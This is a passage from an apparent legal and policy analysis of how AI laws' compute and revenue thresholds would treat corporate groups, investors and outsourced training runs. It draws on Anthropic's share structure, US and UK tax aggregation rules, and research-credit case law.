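Anthropic's unusual division of power among insiders adds to the difficulty created by its large outside investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes two special shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds one and elects a majority of the board. The Founder LLC, owned by the seven co-founders, holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Ordinary public shareholders divide the other 49.9%. Neither special share has any economic value.

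No founder can vote the LLC's share alone. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, the share is divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Anthropic describes itself as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, meaning that one holder or group has more than half the voting power for the election of directors. This status does not settle who would count as its controller under other laws.

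The American merger rules have the clearest test for control. For a company with several classes of shares, *16 C.F.R. Part 801* weights each class by the proportion of directors it elects. If Anthropic's board has seven seats and the trust fills four of them, the trust would have 4/7 of the voting securities, or 57%. The Founder LLC has 50.1% of the votes for the other three seats, so it would have about 21% of the voting securities. The trust would therefore control Anthropic and the Founder LLC would not, even though the LLC can win almost every shareholder vote. If the trustees choose their own successors and nobody else can appoint half of them, the trust would also be the ultimate parent entity.

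Under Rule 405, the trust and the Founder LLC could both be controllers, because the rule covers power from any source. A board majority can replace the chief executive, which is a direct power over management. The founders hold the top executive jobs and decide most shareholder votes. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders run Anthropic indefinitely, because they can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and he thinks the trust would take over only after enough founders had left. If he is right, the founders have the stronger claim to control for now, and control could later pass to the trust without anyone selling shares.

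| Test | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Founder LLC | Amazon and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 405 | Probably controls | Probably controls | Probably do not control |
| US merger notification | Controls, through a majority of the board | Does not control | Do not control |
| EU decisive influence | Probably controls | Perhaps, if it can block strategic decisions | Probably do not control |
| EU group turnover, Article 5(4) | Included, through a majority of the board | Probably included, through 50.1% of general votes | Not included |
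| UK ladder | Probably de facto control | Perhaps a controlling interest | Google had no material influence in 2024; Amazon's position is undecided |

Article 5(4) treats a majority of the votes and a majority of the board as alternative tests of control. In most companies the same shareholder has both, but Anthropic has separated them. It therefore seems to have two controllers under Article 5(4), even though the rule uses fixed percentages.

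None of this changes Anthropic's own status under the state AI laws, since its revenue is far above $500 million, but it could change another company's. Suppose the Founder LLC also owned a small laboratory that did post-training for other developers. If the Founder LLC controls Anthropic, the laboratory has to count Anthropic's revenue and could become a large frontier developer. If only the trust controls Anthropic, the two businesses are not affiliates and the laboratory counts only its own revenue.

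### Whether major investors are affiliates

The best argument for treating Amazon and Google as affiliates of Anthropic rests on Rule 405, under which control can exist "by contract, or otherwise." An AI laboratory can do very little without chips, so votes are not the only source of power over it. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the cloud companies may put their own computing needs first, and sales through their marketplaces made up about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Under an American rule on foreign investment, a small equity stake can be enough for control if the investor also has contractual rights over the company. In an example in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a private equity fund controls a company after buying 7% of its votes and gaining the right to terminate the company's significant contracts.

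Amazon and Google do not appear to have any comparable right. They can advise Anthropic and raise concerns, but that does not give them the power to decide. Their bargaining power is also limited, since Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, and Amazon and Google each have about a seventh of that. A laboratory with several suppliers is in a stronger position than OpenAI was when Microsoft supplied all its compute, and even then the CMA did not find that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Treating all three companies as affiliates would also mean adding Google's revenue to Anthropic's, even though Gemini and Claude compete for the same customers. On the public evidence, neither investor is likely to be an affiliate of Anthropic.

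The argument would be much stronger for a smaller laboratory. Suppose a frontier developer has $40 million in revenue and gets all its chips from one cloud company, which holds 45% of its shares, can veto its business plan, and can cut off the chips at a month's notice. The cloud company falls short of the 50% test, but it can probably direct the laboratory's policies, and a court could well find control under Rule 405. The investor's revenue would then make the laboratory a large frontier developer with a duty to publish a safety framework. In practice, the dispute over investors concerns laboratories like this one, because the best-known developers exceed the revenue threshold on their own.

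### Fixed percentages and open tests

A company can usually apply the 50% test in an afternoon with its share register and a few contracts. The CMA took 15 months to decide what level of control Microsoft had over OpenAI under British merger law, and the facts changed while it was working. OpenAI first told the regulator that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control, but later gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. An AI developer cannot wait for an inquiry like that to learn whether it must report an incident within 72 hours.

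An open test also depends on documents that outsiders rarely see. Google's consultation rights were in a side letter whose first version was dated October 2022. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, the regulator first learned of them in April 2024, during its inquiry into Amazon. A state AI office with a small staff could not ask for such a letter unless it knew one might exist.

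But when the test is a fixed percentage, companies know exactly how to avoid it. Suppose P sells 51% of B to B's employees, keeps 49%, and signs a contract under which B trains only the models that P orders. P has given up its majority and has no formal right to appoint directors, so B leaves the group under the 50% test. A rule that added up the group's compute would then count only A's 9×10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold, even though the work would go on as before. Under Rule 405, the contract could be enough to keep B in the group.

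American merger law has a partial remedy for this. Part 801 requires the agencies to disregard any device that companies adopt to avoid notification, and to look at the substance of the deal. A similar clause would help against P's sale if a regulator could show that P made it to avoid its obligations, but not if P had an ordinary commercial reason, such as giving B's engineers a stake in their work.

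Legislators can also combine the two approaches. An American export-control rule, which FindLaw reproduces as *Code of Federal Regulations Title 22. Foreign Relations § 22.120.40 Affiliate*, defines control as the ability to set a firm's general policies or run its daily operations. It presumes that anyone with at least 25% of the votes has control, unless someone else holds as many or more, and lets the company rebut the presumption. Such a rule would give most companies a quick answer, and a regulator could still pursue an investor that held less than 25% but had power by contract. The investment fund with 25% of a dental start-up, which Ball's draft would automatically treat as a controller, could rebut the presumption by showing that it had no say in how the start-up was run.

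In the sale of B, the outcome would depend on who bought the 51%. If hundreds of employees held it individually, P's 49% would be the largest stake, and P would be presumed to control B unless it proved otherwise. If a single trust held the shares for them, the trust's stake would be larger than P's, the presumption would not apply, and the regulator would have to prove from the contract that P controlled B.

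## When tax law treats separate companies as one

Until the 1970s, an American business could cut its income tax by dividing itself into several corporations, because each corporation paid a lower rate on its first $25,000 of yearly income. A chain of a hundred shops could claim this small-business concession a hundred times by incorporating each shop separately. A compute threshold that applies to each company separately has the same weakness. Congress eventually addressed the tax problem with an aggregation rule, which adds up several companies' figures before comparing them with a threshold.

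### A hundred small corporations

In the late 1960s, as The Harvard Crimson explained, a corporation normally paid 22% on all its taxable income plus a 26% surtax on income above $25,000. Each extra corporation could therefore save its owners 26% of $25,000, or $6,500 a year. A chain with $2.5 million in profit owed $1,193,500 as a single corporation. If it divided the profit equally among a hundred corporations, none owed any surtax, and the chain's total tax fell to $550,000.

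The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could refuse the exemption if the owners had set up a corporation mainly to save tax. But owners could usually give another reason, such as protecting one shop from another's debts, and disputes over motive were slow.

In 1964 Congress added a test based on share ownership. Corporations with the same owners had to share one exemption unless they chose to each keep their own and pay an additional tax, an option described in the Code of Federal Regulations. The additional tax was 6% of each corporation's first $25,000 of income. For the chain of a hundred shops, it came to $150,000 a year, less than a quarter of the $643,500 saved by dividing, so the chain still saved money by staying divided.

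Five years later, the Senate Finance Committee's *Summary of Treasury Department Tax Reform Studies and Proposals* (1969) reported that "many large business organizations" still paid the rate designed for small ones, mainly by forming chains of small corporations. Shoe retailers, consumer finance companies and other retail merchants testified about multiple corporations at the committee's hearings on a reform bill that September, according to its *Tax Reform Act of 1969* (1969). These businesses tend to have many similar branches, which makes them easy to divide.

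Congress then withdrew the extra exemptions over six years, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *General Explanation of the Tax Reform Act of 1969* (1970). For tax years beginning after 1974, the corporations in each "controlled group" shared one $25,000 exemption.

The exemption no longer exists, because Congress adopted a flat corporate tax rate in 2017. Section 1561 of the U.S. tax code now makes a controlled group share a different allowance, generally $250,000, which limits a special tax on profits companies accumulate instead of paying out. Section 1563's definition of a controlled group has outlasted its original purpose, and the rules on pensions and the research tax credit both use versions of it.

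### The arithmetic of common ownership

A parent and its subsidiary form a controlled group if the parent owns at least 80% of the subsidiary's votes or of the value of its shares. The group extends down a chain of companies as long as each link meets the same test. P owns all of A and B, so the three are a controlled group. The 80% test is easier to escape than the 50% test in merger law, since P could take B out of the group by selling just over a fifth of B's shares. Partly for this reason, several tax provisions that borrow the definition lower the figure to "more than 50%".

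Businesses can also have the same owners without having a parent company. For these, the U.S. Code has a "brother-sister" test. Five or fewer individuals, estates or trusts must together own more than 50% of the votes or value of each corporation, but each owner's shares count only as far as that owner's holdings in all the corporations are identical. For two corporations, this means taking the smaller of each owner's two holdings and adding up the results:

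identical ownership = sum over all owners of the smaller of (share of A, share of B)

Suppose there is no P, and two founders own A and B directly.

| | Share of A | Share of B | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First founder | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Second founder | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 70% |

Identical ownership is 70%, so A and B are a controlled group. Under the 50% test in merger law they would not be grouped, because the first founder controls A, the second controls B, and nobody controls both. The tax test is better suited to founders who run several companies together and hold different stakes in each.

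Founders can still plan around the test. If one founder held 75% of A and 25% of B, and the other held the reverse, their identical ownership would be exactly 50%. The test requires more than 50%, so A and B would be separate, although the same two people owned all of both. Founders who want two allowances can set up the companies this way from the start. Putting shares in someone else's name is less likely to work, since the rules often treat shares held by a founder's spouse or young child as the founder's own.

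The test used to also require the five or fewer owners to hold at least 80% of each corporation. In *United States v. Vogel Fertilizer* (1982), reproduced on FindLaw, the Supreme Court decided whose shares counted toward the 80%. Arthur Vogel owned about 77% of a fertilizer company and most of a popcorn company. The fertilizer company's other shareholder owned no shares in the popcorn company. The IRS counted both men's shares, which brought the fertilizer company to 100%. According to Tax Notes, the Court counted only people who owned stock in every corporation in the supposed group. Vogel's 77% fell short of the 80%, so each company kept its own exemption.

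In 2004 Congress dropped the 80% condition for shared allowances, but it still applies for other purposes, including pensions. The test is almost entirely arithmetic, yet it needed a Supreme Court ruling and then an amendment.

Under the tax rules, anyone with an option to buy shares counts as already owning them. If SpaceX's right to buy Cursor was such an option, the two companies would have been a controlled group from the day SpaceX acquired the right. A compute rule with the same provision would treat Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7 alike, and a regulator wouldn't have to decide whether SpaceX already had the power to direct Cursor.

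The timing rules are a worse fit. The IRS tests membership on 31 December and generally leaves out a company that belonged to the group for less than half of the days in the year before that date. Without the option rule, Cursor would not share SpaceX's allowance for 2026, because SpaceX owned it for only 139 of those 364 days. A's 70-day share of the training run could begin and end between one 31 December and the next, so a compute rule would have to test ownership during the training.

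### One allowance for the group

A controlled group has to divide its allowance among its members. The Internal Revenue Service (2004) gives an example from 1975, when the surtax exemption had risen to $50,000. Four corporations that had not agreed on a division started with $12,500 each. According to *Apportionment of surtax exemption* in the Code of Federal Regulations, members could instead adopt a plan that gave them unequal amounts if they all consented and the total did not exceed $50,000.

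The equivalent rule for compute would give each group one allowance of 10^26 operations. A and B together used 1.5×10^26, so their group would exceed the allowance by 5×10^25. P could not increase it by founding more subsidiaries. A shared allowance would also suit the cap on developers' inputs that the SAFE AI Act would permit.

Which company went over would depend on how the group divided the allowance. If P, A and B had equal shares of about 3.3×10^25, both A and B would exceed theirs. But P could arrange a plan that gave A 9×10^25 and B the remaining 10^25, so that only B went over. No plan could keep both under, because the shares add up to 10^26 and the companies together used more than that.

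It matters little to the government which member of a group uses the tax exemption, provided the group uses it only once. The choice could matter a great deal under an AI law, because B might have no safety staff and no records of the pre-training. There is also less reason to divide a compute threshold. A corporation that earned one dollar too much paid surtax on that dollar alone, whereas a developer that slightly exceeds 10^26 operations takes on the full set of duties. A legislature should therefore apply a single threshold to the whole group, as tax law does, but not let the members divide it. It could then decide separately which company has to file the reports.

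### Companies joined by the work they do

The founders with 75% and 25% stakes escape any rule that depends only on ownership. American pension law covers businesses like theirs through the *affiliated service group* rule in section 414(m) of the tax code.

An employer gets tax relief for a pension plan only if the plan covers enough of its ordinary employees as well as the best-paid ones. In the 1970s, some doctors and other professionals avoided this requirement by each forming a personal corporation. The corporations became partners in a separate business that employed the nurses and secretaries. If no corporation owned more than half of that business, none controlled it, and the doctors could give themselves generous pensions and leave out the staff. The Tax Court accepted an arrangement of this kind in 1979, and Congress passed section 414(m) the following year.

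The section starts from a business that provides services, such as the partnership that employed the nurses. Another service business joins its group by owning any share of it and either regularly working for it or regularly working with it for customers. A business can also join if the group's highly paid staff own at least 10% of it and a significant part of its business is doing work for the group that employees in the field traditionally did. Congress later added companies whose main business is managing another company, which need no ownership link. Most pension rules then treat everyone in the group as working for a single employer.

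A compute rule on this model would add up two companies' operations if one owned part of the other and they regularly trained models together. It would cover the sale described earlier, in which P sells 51% of B to B's employees but B keeps training only the models that P orders. P's remaining 49% would count because the rule sets no minimum stake, and the training contract would meet the requirement that the companies regularly work together. P would have to sell its remaining shares to get B out of the group, and it would then lose its share of B's profits.

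A rule this broad could also bring in investors that do no training. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and regularly provides it with cloud computing, which is a service in the ordinary sense. If the group rule also applied to revenue, a small laboratory with a similar investor would have to count the investor's revenue as its own. To avoid this, the rule would need to cover only specified services, such as designing or running the training, and exclude the supply of computing power.

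### The British rule against splitting a business

British value-added tax (VAT) has a rule for treating separate businesses as one that does not depend on who owns them. A business must register for VAT when its yearly sales pass a threshold, currently £90,000, and must then generally charge the tax on its sales. A couple who run a pub might try to avoid registering by having one of them sell the drinks and the other the food, so that each business stays below the threshold.

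The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), can respond with a direction that treats the separate businesses as one. HMRC's *VAT Single Entity and Disaggregation*, an internal manual, sets out three conditions. Each person covered by the direction must make or have made taxable sales. Those sales must form part of wider activities that the person carries on, or used to carry on, with others. The combined activities must be large enough to require registration.

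The direction's purpose must be to prevent an artificial separation from resulting in VAT avoidance. To judge whether a separation is artificial, HMRC considers how closely the businesses are linked financially, economically and organisationally. Platinum Media Group (2018) gives examples of each. Financial links include shared bank accounts or accounting records; economic links include shared customers, advertising or phone numbers; and organisational links include shared managers, staff or equipment.

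Parliament added the part about links in 1997. TaxationWeb's *Separation of business activities* says the amendment greatly strengthened the authority's position. Until then, officials also had to be satisfied that avoiding registration was one of the main reasons for the split. Britain and the United States both moved away from relying on proof of motive. Congress chose a test based on shareholdings, which a company can check for itself. The links Parliament chose are harder to avoid by restructuring, but an official has to weigh them.

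The wording about past activities fits training done in stages well. A's pre-training and B's reinforcement learning are parts of a wider activity, even though A finished before B began. P funds both companies, they are working on one product for the same customers, and they may share engineers. Together they pass 10^26 operations. A regulator with this power could treat A and B as one developer, and could do the same for SpaceX and Cursor before the purchase if their links were close enough. New York's law doesn't give courts such a list for interpreting "group of persons acting in concert", but a regulation could.

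But a test of artificiality would not cover a genuine sale. If an unrelated B bought A's base model at a market price and trained it further with its own staff, the separation would be real, and no direction could be made to treat the two companies as one. That is the right result for VAT, because the threshold is meant to spare small businesses and B really is a separate business. The case for the same result is weaker in AI, since the finished model took 1.5×10^26 operations to train whatever the relationship between the two companies.

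A direction may also come too late, because it applies only from the current date or a future one, as the accountancy firm Monahans explains in *VAT & Disaggregation* (2019). HMRC can go back up to 20 years only if it shows there was one business all along. On 50,000 chips, A's stage would take 70 days and B's about 141, because B gets less out of each chip. A regulator that needed a year to investigate would therefore finish after the model was trained and probably released. It could still require reports about the model from then on, but nobody would have had to report an incident during the training.

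### Whether businesses really split

The best-known evidence comes from Japan, which introduced a 3% VAT in April 1989. Businesses with sales below 500 million yen, about $3.3 million, could use a simplified method that assumed they had spent 80% of their sales on taxed supplies, so they owed 0.6% of sales. A company that actually spent 65% would have owed 1.05% under the normal method, so with sales near the threshold it saved about 2.3 million yen, or $15,000, a year. A company with sales of just under a billion yen could save twice that by splitting into two equal companies that each qualified.

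Onji (2009), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, compared the sizes of Japanese companies before and after the tax and found that they clustered just below the threshold. The preprint, Onji (2006), gives the figures, which cover an average of 14,800 companies a year, all from groups headed by listed companies. Onji compared 1988 with 1990 and adjusted for changes in the companies' age, industry, region and other characteristics. The concentration of companies at the threshold rose by 12.4%, and almost all of the increase remained after the adjustment. Companies with sales between roughly 570 million and 990 million yen, which could get entirely below the threshold by splitting in two, became rarer. The same comparison for 1998 and 2000, when there was no threshold at that level, found no such change.

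Clustering alone doesn't prove that companies split up, since they could also have held back sales or misreported them. The preprint therefore also examines 7,619 subsidiaries that 1,842 parent companies founded between 1985 and 1998. Onji estimates that the tax motivated the founding of 10.7% to 12.7% of the subsidiaries created from July 1988, when the reform was already public, to March 1991. Most of the response came within a year and a half of the tax taking effect. A gain of $10,000 to $25,000 a year per company was enough to prompt it, at least in the smaller groups.

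In one case, little had to change inside the business. As the tax bill was passing the lower house, the trucking group S-Line founded a subsidiary with the same representative, address and phone number as an existing one. The two had combined sales of 529 million yen, just over the threshold. On the British list, the shared phone number alone would count as an economic link, and the common management would count as an organisational one. Japan also had a rule against splitting, but it applied only to certain ways of financing a new company and certain ownership patterns, and it let a subsidiary in a different industry from its parent be taxed separately in later years. Onji judged the rule easy to avoid.

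Tax-motivated splitting cost the Japanese government about 22 billion yen in 1990, a modest 3.4% of the revenue it gave up by favouring small businesses. Most of the benefit went to businesses that would have been below the threshold without splitting.

Massenz (2025), in *Tax-motivated firm splitting*, objects that Onji's published article does not test splitting directly and leaves out the private companies most likely to respond. Massenz used Dutch tax records for private companies whose owners also work in them. From 2009, a Dutch company paid 20% tax on its first €200,000 of profit and 25.5% above that, so splitting in two could save up to €11,000 a year. In 2012 the Netherlands also abolished the requirement to put €18,000 of capital into a new company.

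Massenz compared companies that had earned between €175,000 and €300,000 before the reform with slightly less profitable ones. The number of companies per owner rose by 0.4% more in the group with the stronger incentive, but only after founding a company became cheap. Total assets, employment and the range of industries did not change detectably, so the owners seem to have founded more companies to do the same work.

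Dutch law already allowed a form of aggregation: a parent that owned at least 95% of a subsidiary could choose to file a joint tax return with it. After the reform, companies with more to gain from separate returns became 1.8 percentage points less likely to file jointly. If companies can decline aggregation, it will mostly apply to those that lose nothing by it, as Congress had found with the tax election it offered companies in 1964.

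A Chinese energy conservation programme for large manufacturers is a closer parallel to a compute rule, because it regulated an input to production. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Conglomerates*, found that the regulated companies cut their output and moved some production to unregulated companies in the same conglomerate, and did not become more energy-efficient. P could respond to a compute rule similarly, by moving the last stage of training to a subsidiary outside the rule. In Peru, where certain regulations apply to firms with 20 or more formal employees, Dabla-Norris, Jaramillo Mayor and colleagues (2018), in *Size Dependent Policies, Informality and Misallocation*, found patterns that could reflect firms splitting, staying small or changing the kind of workers they employed.

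Much less evidence exists on what happens when a government tightens its rules. Massenz describes a study by Agostini, Engel and colleagues (2018) of a Chilean reform that restricted special tax regimes for small businesses. The income that individuals reported under those regimes fell, while their reported income from other sources rose. This suggests people had been using the regimes for tax planning and stopped when it became harder, but the study did not measure whether they merged companies they had divided.

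These results make it plausible that companies would deliberately divide a training run, but they don't show that many would. Handing over a file of parameter values costs little, and an independent audit would probably cost far more than the $15,000 a year at stake in Japan. But the response in Japan came from the smaller groups, and Onji found no significant effect among those with large parents. A leading AI laboratory that already publishes a safety framework would save little by dividing a run and would risk embarrassment. The temptation is probably greatest for a group that is training its first model near the threshold and has no compliance staff yet.

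### When compute should not be added

A tax authority can always add up a group's income, because a dollar of income is the same whichever subsidiary earns it. Operations differ because they may go into unrelated models. If A trains a chatbot with 9×10^25 operations and B trains an unrelated weather model with 6×10^25, the group has used 1.5×10^26 operations but has no model above the threshold. A shared allowance copied directly from tax law would make P's group a frontier developer even though it has no frontier model.

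A compute rule should therefore add up affiliates' operations only when they went into the same model or into an earlier model from which it descends:

group compute for a model = the group's operations on that model + its operations on every model it descends from

| What A and B do | All the group's operations | Operations behind its largest model |
|---|---|---|
| A trains a base model with 9×10^25, and B continues it with 6×10^25 | 1.5×10^26 | 1.5×10^26 |
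| A trains a chatbot with 9×10^25, and B trains a separate weather model with 6×10^25 | 1.5×10^26 | 9×10^25 |
| A trains a base model with 9×10^25, and B makes two versions with 8×10^24 each | 1.06×10^26 | 9.8×10^25 |
| B then merges the two versions into one | 1.06×10^26 | 1.06×10^26 |

In the third case, each version's total includes A's operations but not those used to make the other version, so neither passes 10^26. If B then merges the two by averaging their parameters, a common technique that takes very little compute, the merged model's total includes the operations used for both versions and crosses the threshold. The regulator has to count A's base model only once, because adding the two versions' totals would count it twice and give 1.96×10^26.

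The tax exemption was also a yearly amount. If the compute allowance reset each January, A could finish pre-training in December and B could begin the model's reinforcement learning a few weeks later without either year's total reaching 10^26. Because a model keeps what it learned in earlier years, the count has to include all the training that anyone in the group does on it, in any year.

That makes the records harder to check than a tax return. The IRS can usually check a subsidiary's reported income against the accounts of its customers and banks. To show that B's model descends from A's, a regulator would need training logs, a record of the transfer or access to both sets of weights, all of which P's group would hold. Ball's draft statute would require a chain of custody for such files, which would at least give the regulator a document to start from.

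## Rented computers and outsourced training runs

Rules that group companies by ownership do not help with Variant 2, because P and C have no common owner. Their only link is a contract under which P pays C to do the work. Which of them counts as the developer depends largely on which decisions the contract leaves to each.

### Three kinds of contract

In a *bare rental*, C supplies machines, power and a network, and P's engineers do everything else, including choosing the training data, the model's design and when to stop training. The weights sit on C's machines, but P controls access to them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar division for security, in which the compute provider protects the building, hardware and network, while the customer protects its own data and decides which employees can access it. P pays by the chip-hour, even if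 the model turns out badly.

In a *managed training service*, C's software and engineers run the job. P typically supplies the data and a budget and picks from the designs C supports. C's staff set the technical details and may advise P when to stop training. C may keep the weights and let P use the model only through C's servers. P usually pays for the machine time regardless of the quality of the result, although C may have to redo work its own staff spoiled.

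In a *commission*, P orders a finished model that meets a specification, such as minimum scores on agreed tests, and C decides how to meet it. C holds the weights until delivery. C bears the cost of failure if the price is fixed and due only on acceptance, but P bears it if P has agreed to cover C's costs whatever happens.

| | Bare rental | Managed service | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the data | Customer | Usually the customer | Supplier, within the specification |
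| Who chooses the design | Customer | Customer, from the supplier's options | Supplier |
| Who decides when to stop | Customer | Customer, on the supplier's advice | Supplier, once the model passes |
| Who holds the weights during training | Customer, on the supplier's machines | Often the supplier | Supplier |
| Who bears the cost of failure | Customer | Mostly the customer | Depends on the payment terms |

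Few of these contracts are public, and many probably mix the three types. P might commission a model but insist on using its own training data, or rent bare machines and then ask C's engineers to fix a run that keeps crashing.

### Which party "trained" the model

A bare rental is the easy case under the state laws. P, not C, is the developer, because P's engineers trained the model and P used the computing power, even though C owned the chips. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide to New York's amended act, likewise concludes that companies are not frontier developers if they only use, license or host models that others developed, or build applications on them.

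That conclusion depends on the word "only". In Variant 2, C's engineers carry out all 1.5×10^26 operations, so C does far more than host, and the model is not one that somebody else developed. C then fits the definition in all three states, and nobody has to add up affiliates' compute or decide whether one company inherits another's.

A managed service is harder to classify, because C's staff may do anything from replacing broken chips to designing the training. A sensible test would be whether they made choices that shaped the weights. An engineer who replaces a failed chip and restarts the job from the last saved copy leaves the model much as P planned it. One who chooses the data mix or the reinforcement learning tasks is training the model in the ordinary sense. None of the state laws spells out this test, but C's job records and the emails between the two companies would often show who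 made the decisions.

P's own status depends mainly on the words "initiated the training". P's order started the project, so P fits the wider meaning of the phrase better than a parent that merely approved a subsidiary's budget. But in California and New York, P must also have used the computing power or intend to use it. A customer that rents machines uses them, but one that orders a finished model does so only in a loose sense, because the contractor operates the machines. P is therefore probably not a frontier developer in those two states, though it could be one in Illinois. In the EU, P would be the provider if it released the model there under its own name.

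The state laws would then count C's revenue but not P's, because a customer is not an affiliate. Suppose C is a specialist laboratory with $80 million in yearly revenue, and P has $2 billion. C is below the $500 million threshold, so it is not a large frontier developer, and nobody has to publish a safety framework. If P had hired the same engineers as employees and rented the machines itself, P would have been a large frontier developer. If C were a big cloud company, its own revenue would exceed $500 million, and it would have to publish a framework.

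C would also be responsible for the transparency report. When C hands over a finished model for P to sell, C is probably deploying it, because the transfer is for use rather than further development. The report must give the release date and intended uses, and P is likely to know more about both. C would need to get this information from P before delivery, and P could later change its plans without a duty to correct the report.

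### Both parties, or neither

Nothing in the three definitions limits a model to one developer. If P's researchers choose the data and the design, and direct C's engineers daily, both companies arguably trained the model. Both could also have used the same 1.5×10^26 operations, since two people can use one machine. Duplicate reports would waste some effort, but they would let a regulator compare two accounts of the same incident.

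SpaceX's original agreement with Cursor, in which SpaceX was the customer but supplied the supercomputer, could have led to this result. If Cursor's engineers had trained a model above the threshold on SpaceX's chips, Cursor would have used the computing power directly. SpaceX could hardly have argued that it used none, since it operated the machines and was paying for the project.

It is also possible that neither party is a developer. Suppose P commissions the pre-training from C and the reinforcement learning from another unrelated contractor, D. C uses 9×10^25 operations and D uses 6×10^25, so in California and New York both contractors are probably below the threshold on their own compute. P ordered the whole 1.5×10^26 but used none of it. New York could try to treat all three as a group acting in concert, but P and its contractors are less like a single organisation than a parent and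 its subsidiaries are. In Illinois, D is probably a frontier developer because it trained the finished model.

The simplest fix would be to count computing power that a person used "or paid another to use on the person's behalf". P would then be responsible for the full amount in every version of Variant 2. The contractors could remain developers too if they passed the threshold themselves.

### Whose research it is under American tax law

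The US research tax credit, created in 1981 and now in section 41 of the tax code, rewards companies for increasing their research spending. Congress did not want two companies to claim the credit for the same work, so there are rules for whether paid research counts as the customer's or the contractor's.

Payments for the right to use computers in research count as the customer's own research costs, alongside wages and supplies. For tax purposes, a company that rents a data centre and trains a model there is therefore doing its own research. Payments to a contractor for research can also count, but generally at only 65%. If P spends the example's $506 million on renting machines, the full amount can count toward the credit, but if it pays C the same sum to do the research, only about $329 million can. Companies and the tax authorities therefore already have a reason to distinguish renting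 computers from commissioning research.

A customer can count a contractor's work toward the research tax credit only if it made the agreement before the work began, has a right to the results, and must pay even if the research fails. The contractor can claim the full credit for its own costs only if its payment depends on success and it keeps "substantial rights" in the results. The Tax Adviser calls these two conditions the risk standard and the substantial-rights standard. Courts worked out their meaning in disputes over military contracts.

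In 1982 Fairchild Industries agreed to develop a training aircraft for the US Air Force, and it spent $216.1 million on the development phase. Congress cancelled the programme in 1986, and under a settlement the Air Force's payments came to $120.6 million in total. The Internal Revenue Service treated the 55.8% of the research that the Air Force had paid for as government-funded, and disallowed $5.8 million of Fairchild's tax credits. In *Fairchild Industries v. United States* (1995), the Federal Circuit, an appeals court, ruled for Fairchild because the Air Force owed money only for work that it had inspected and accepted, so Fairchild bore the risk of failure on each item.

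Fairchild received regular payments during the work, but the court treated them as loans because the company had to return them if it did not deliver. It also made no difference that Fairchild expected to succeed. The test was "who bears the research costs upon failure", which was determined by the contract's terms on the day the parties signed. The court thought this timing mattered because a tax incentive works only if a company knows about it before spending the money. An AI developer similarly needs to know before a run starts whether it will have reporting duties.

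*Lockheed Martin Corp. v. United States* (2000) concerned the other standard, substantial rights. Lockheed had developed missiles and targeting systems under contracts that let the government use its technical data and share the data with others. Lockheed also needed official approval for some sales and had to repay part of the development cost when it sold to private customers. The trial court held that Lockheed's remaining rights were not substantial. The Federal Circuit disagreed because Lockheed could still use the results in its own business, and substantial rights did not have to be exclusive.

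Payment terms can be less obvious than those in Fairchild's contract. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Capped Cost-Plus Contracts Amounted to Funded Research, Research Credit Denied* describes a 2015 case in which the consulting firm Geosyntec billed its clients for its costs up to a maximum. Geosyntec would lose money if its costs exceeded the cap, but it did not have to succeed to be paid, so the courts treated the clients as having funded the work. A training contract that bills for chip-hours and engineers' time up to a fixed budget looks much the same, so the research would probably belong to P.

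Applied to Variant 2, with P entitled to use the model in every case, the two standards give these results:

| | C may reuse the results | P has exclusive rights to the results |
|---|---|---|
| P pays whether or not the model succeeds | P's research, though C may claim costs beyond what P pays | P's research |
| P pays only if the model passes its tests | C's research | Neither company can claim |

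The bottom right cell shows what Tax Notes calls an "asymmetry", in which P cannot claim because it took no risk and C cannot claim because it kept no rights. This combination is plausible for a weights file, because a careful customer would want to pay only for a model that works and would not want the contractor to sell a copy to the customer's competitors. The experience C's engineers gain on the job does not help C claim, because the rules treat it as an incidental benefit.

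Tax law can tolerate the empty cell, where neither company qualifies, because only the two companies lose and they could have written a different contract. Under an AI law, the companies might prefer to be in that cell, and the public would lose the safety reports. A legislature that borrowed the two standards would need a default, such as making P the developer whenever neither company qualifies. It would also have to accept that the parties could move the duties from P to C by changing a payment clause, even if the same people kept making the same decisions about the model.

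### Who controls the risk

International tax rules partly address that last problem. *Transfer pricing* rules require companies in the same group to charge each other roughly what unrelated companies would, so that the group cannot shift its profits to a low-tax country by setting artificial prices. A subsidiary in a tax haven might, for example, pay for research done elsewhere and then claim all the profit as its reward for taking the risk.

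Guidelines from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, look beyond the contract in such a case. A company counts as bearing a risk only if it controls the risk and has the money to absorb the loss. It controls the risk if its own people are able to decide whether to take it on and how to respond as things change, and actually make those decisions. A subsidiary that only supplies money gets no more than a modest return on it.

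A company can hire someone else to do the research and still control the risk, but it has to set the objectives, choose the contractor, check progress and be able to change or end the contract. Suppose P decides how large the model should be, releases the budget in stages, reads the test results each month and can call off the run. P controls the risk under this approach, even though C's engineers perform every operation and C may have agreed to a fixed price. If P is a supermarket chain with nobody who can interpret the test results, C probably controls the risk instead, regardless of who pays if the run fails.

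This suits AI safety better than the American credit rules do, because a company that can stop a run or change its design can also make it safer. A regulator could also use this approach to define "initiated", saying that a customer initiates training when it sets the objectives and has the staff and authority to stop the work. Ball's draft statute comes close, requiring that a developer determine the objectives and perform or direct the training.

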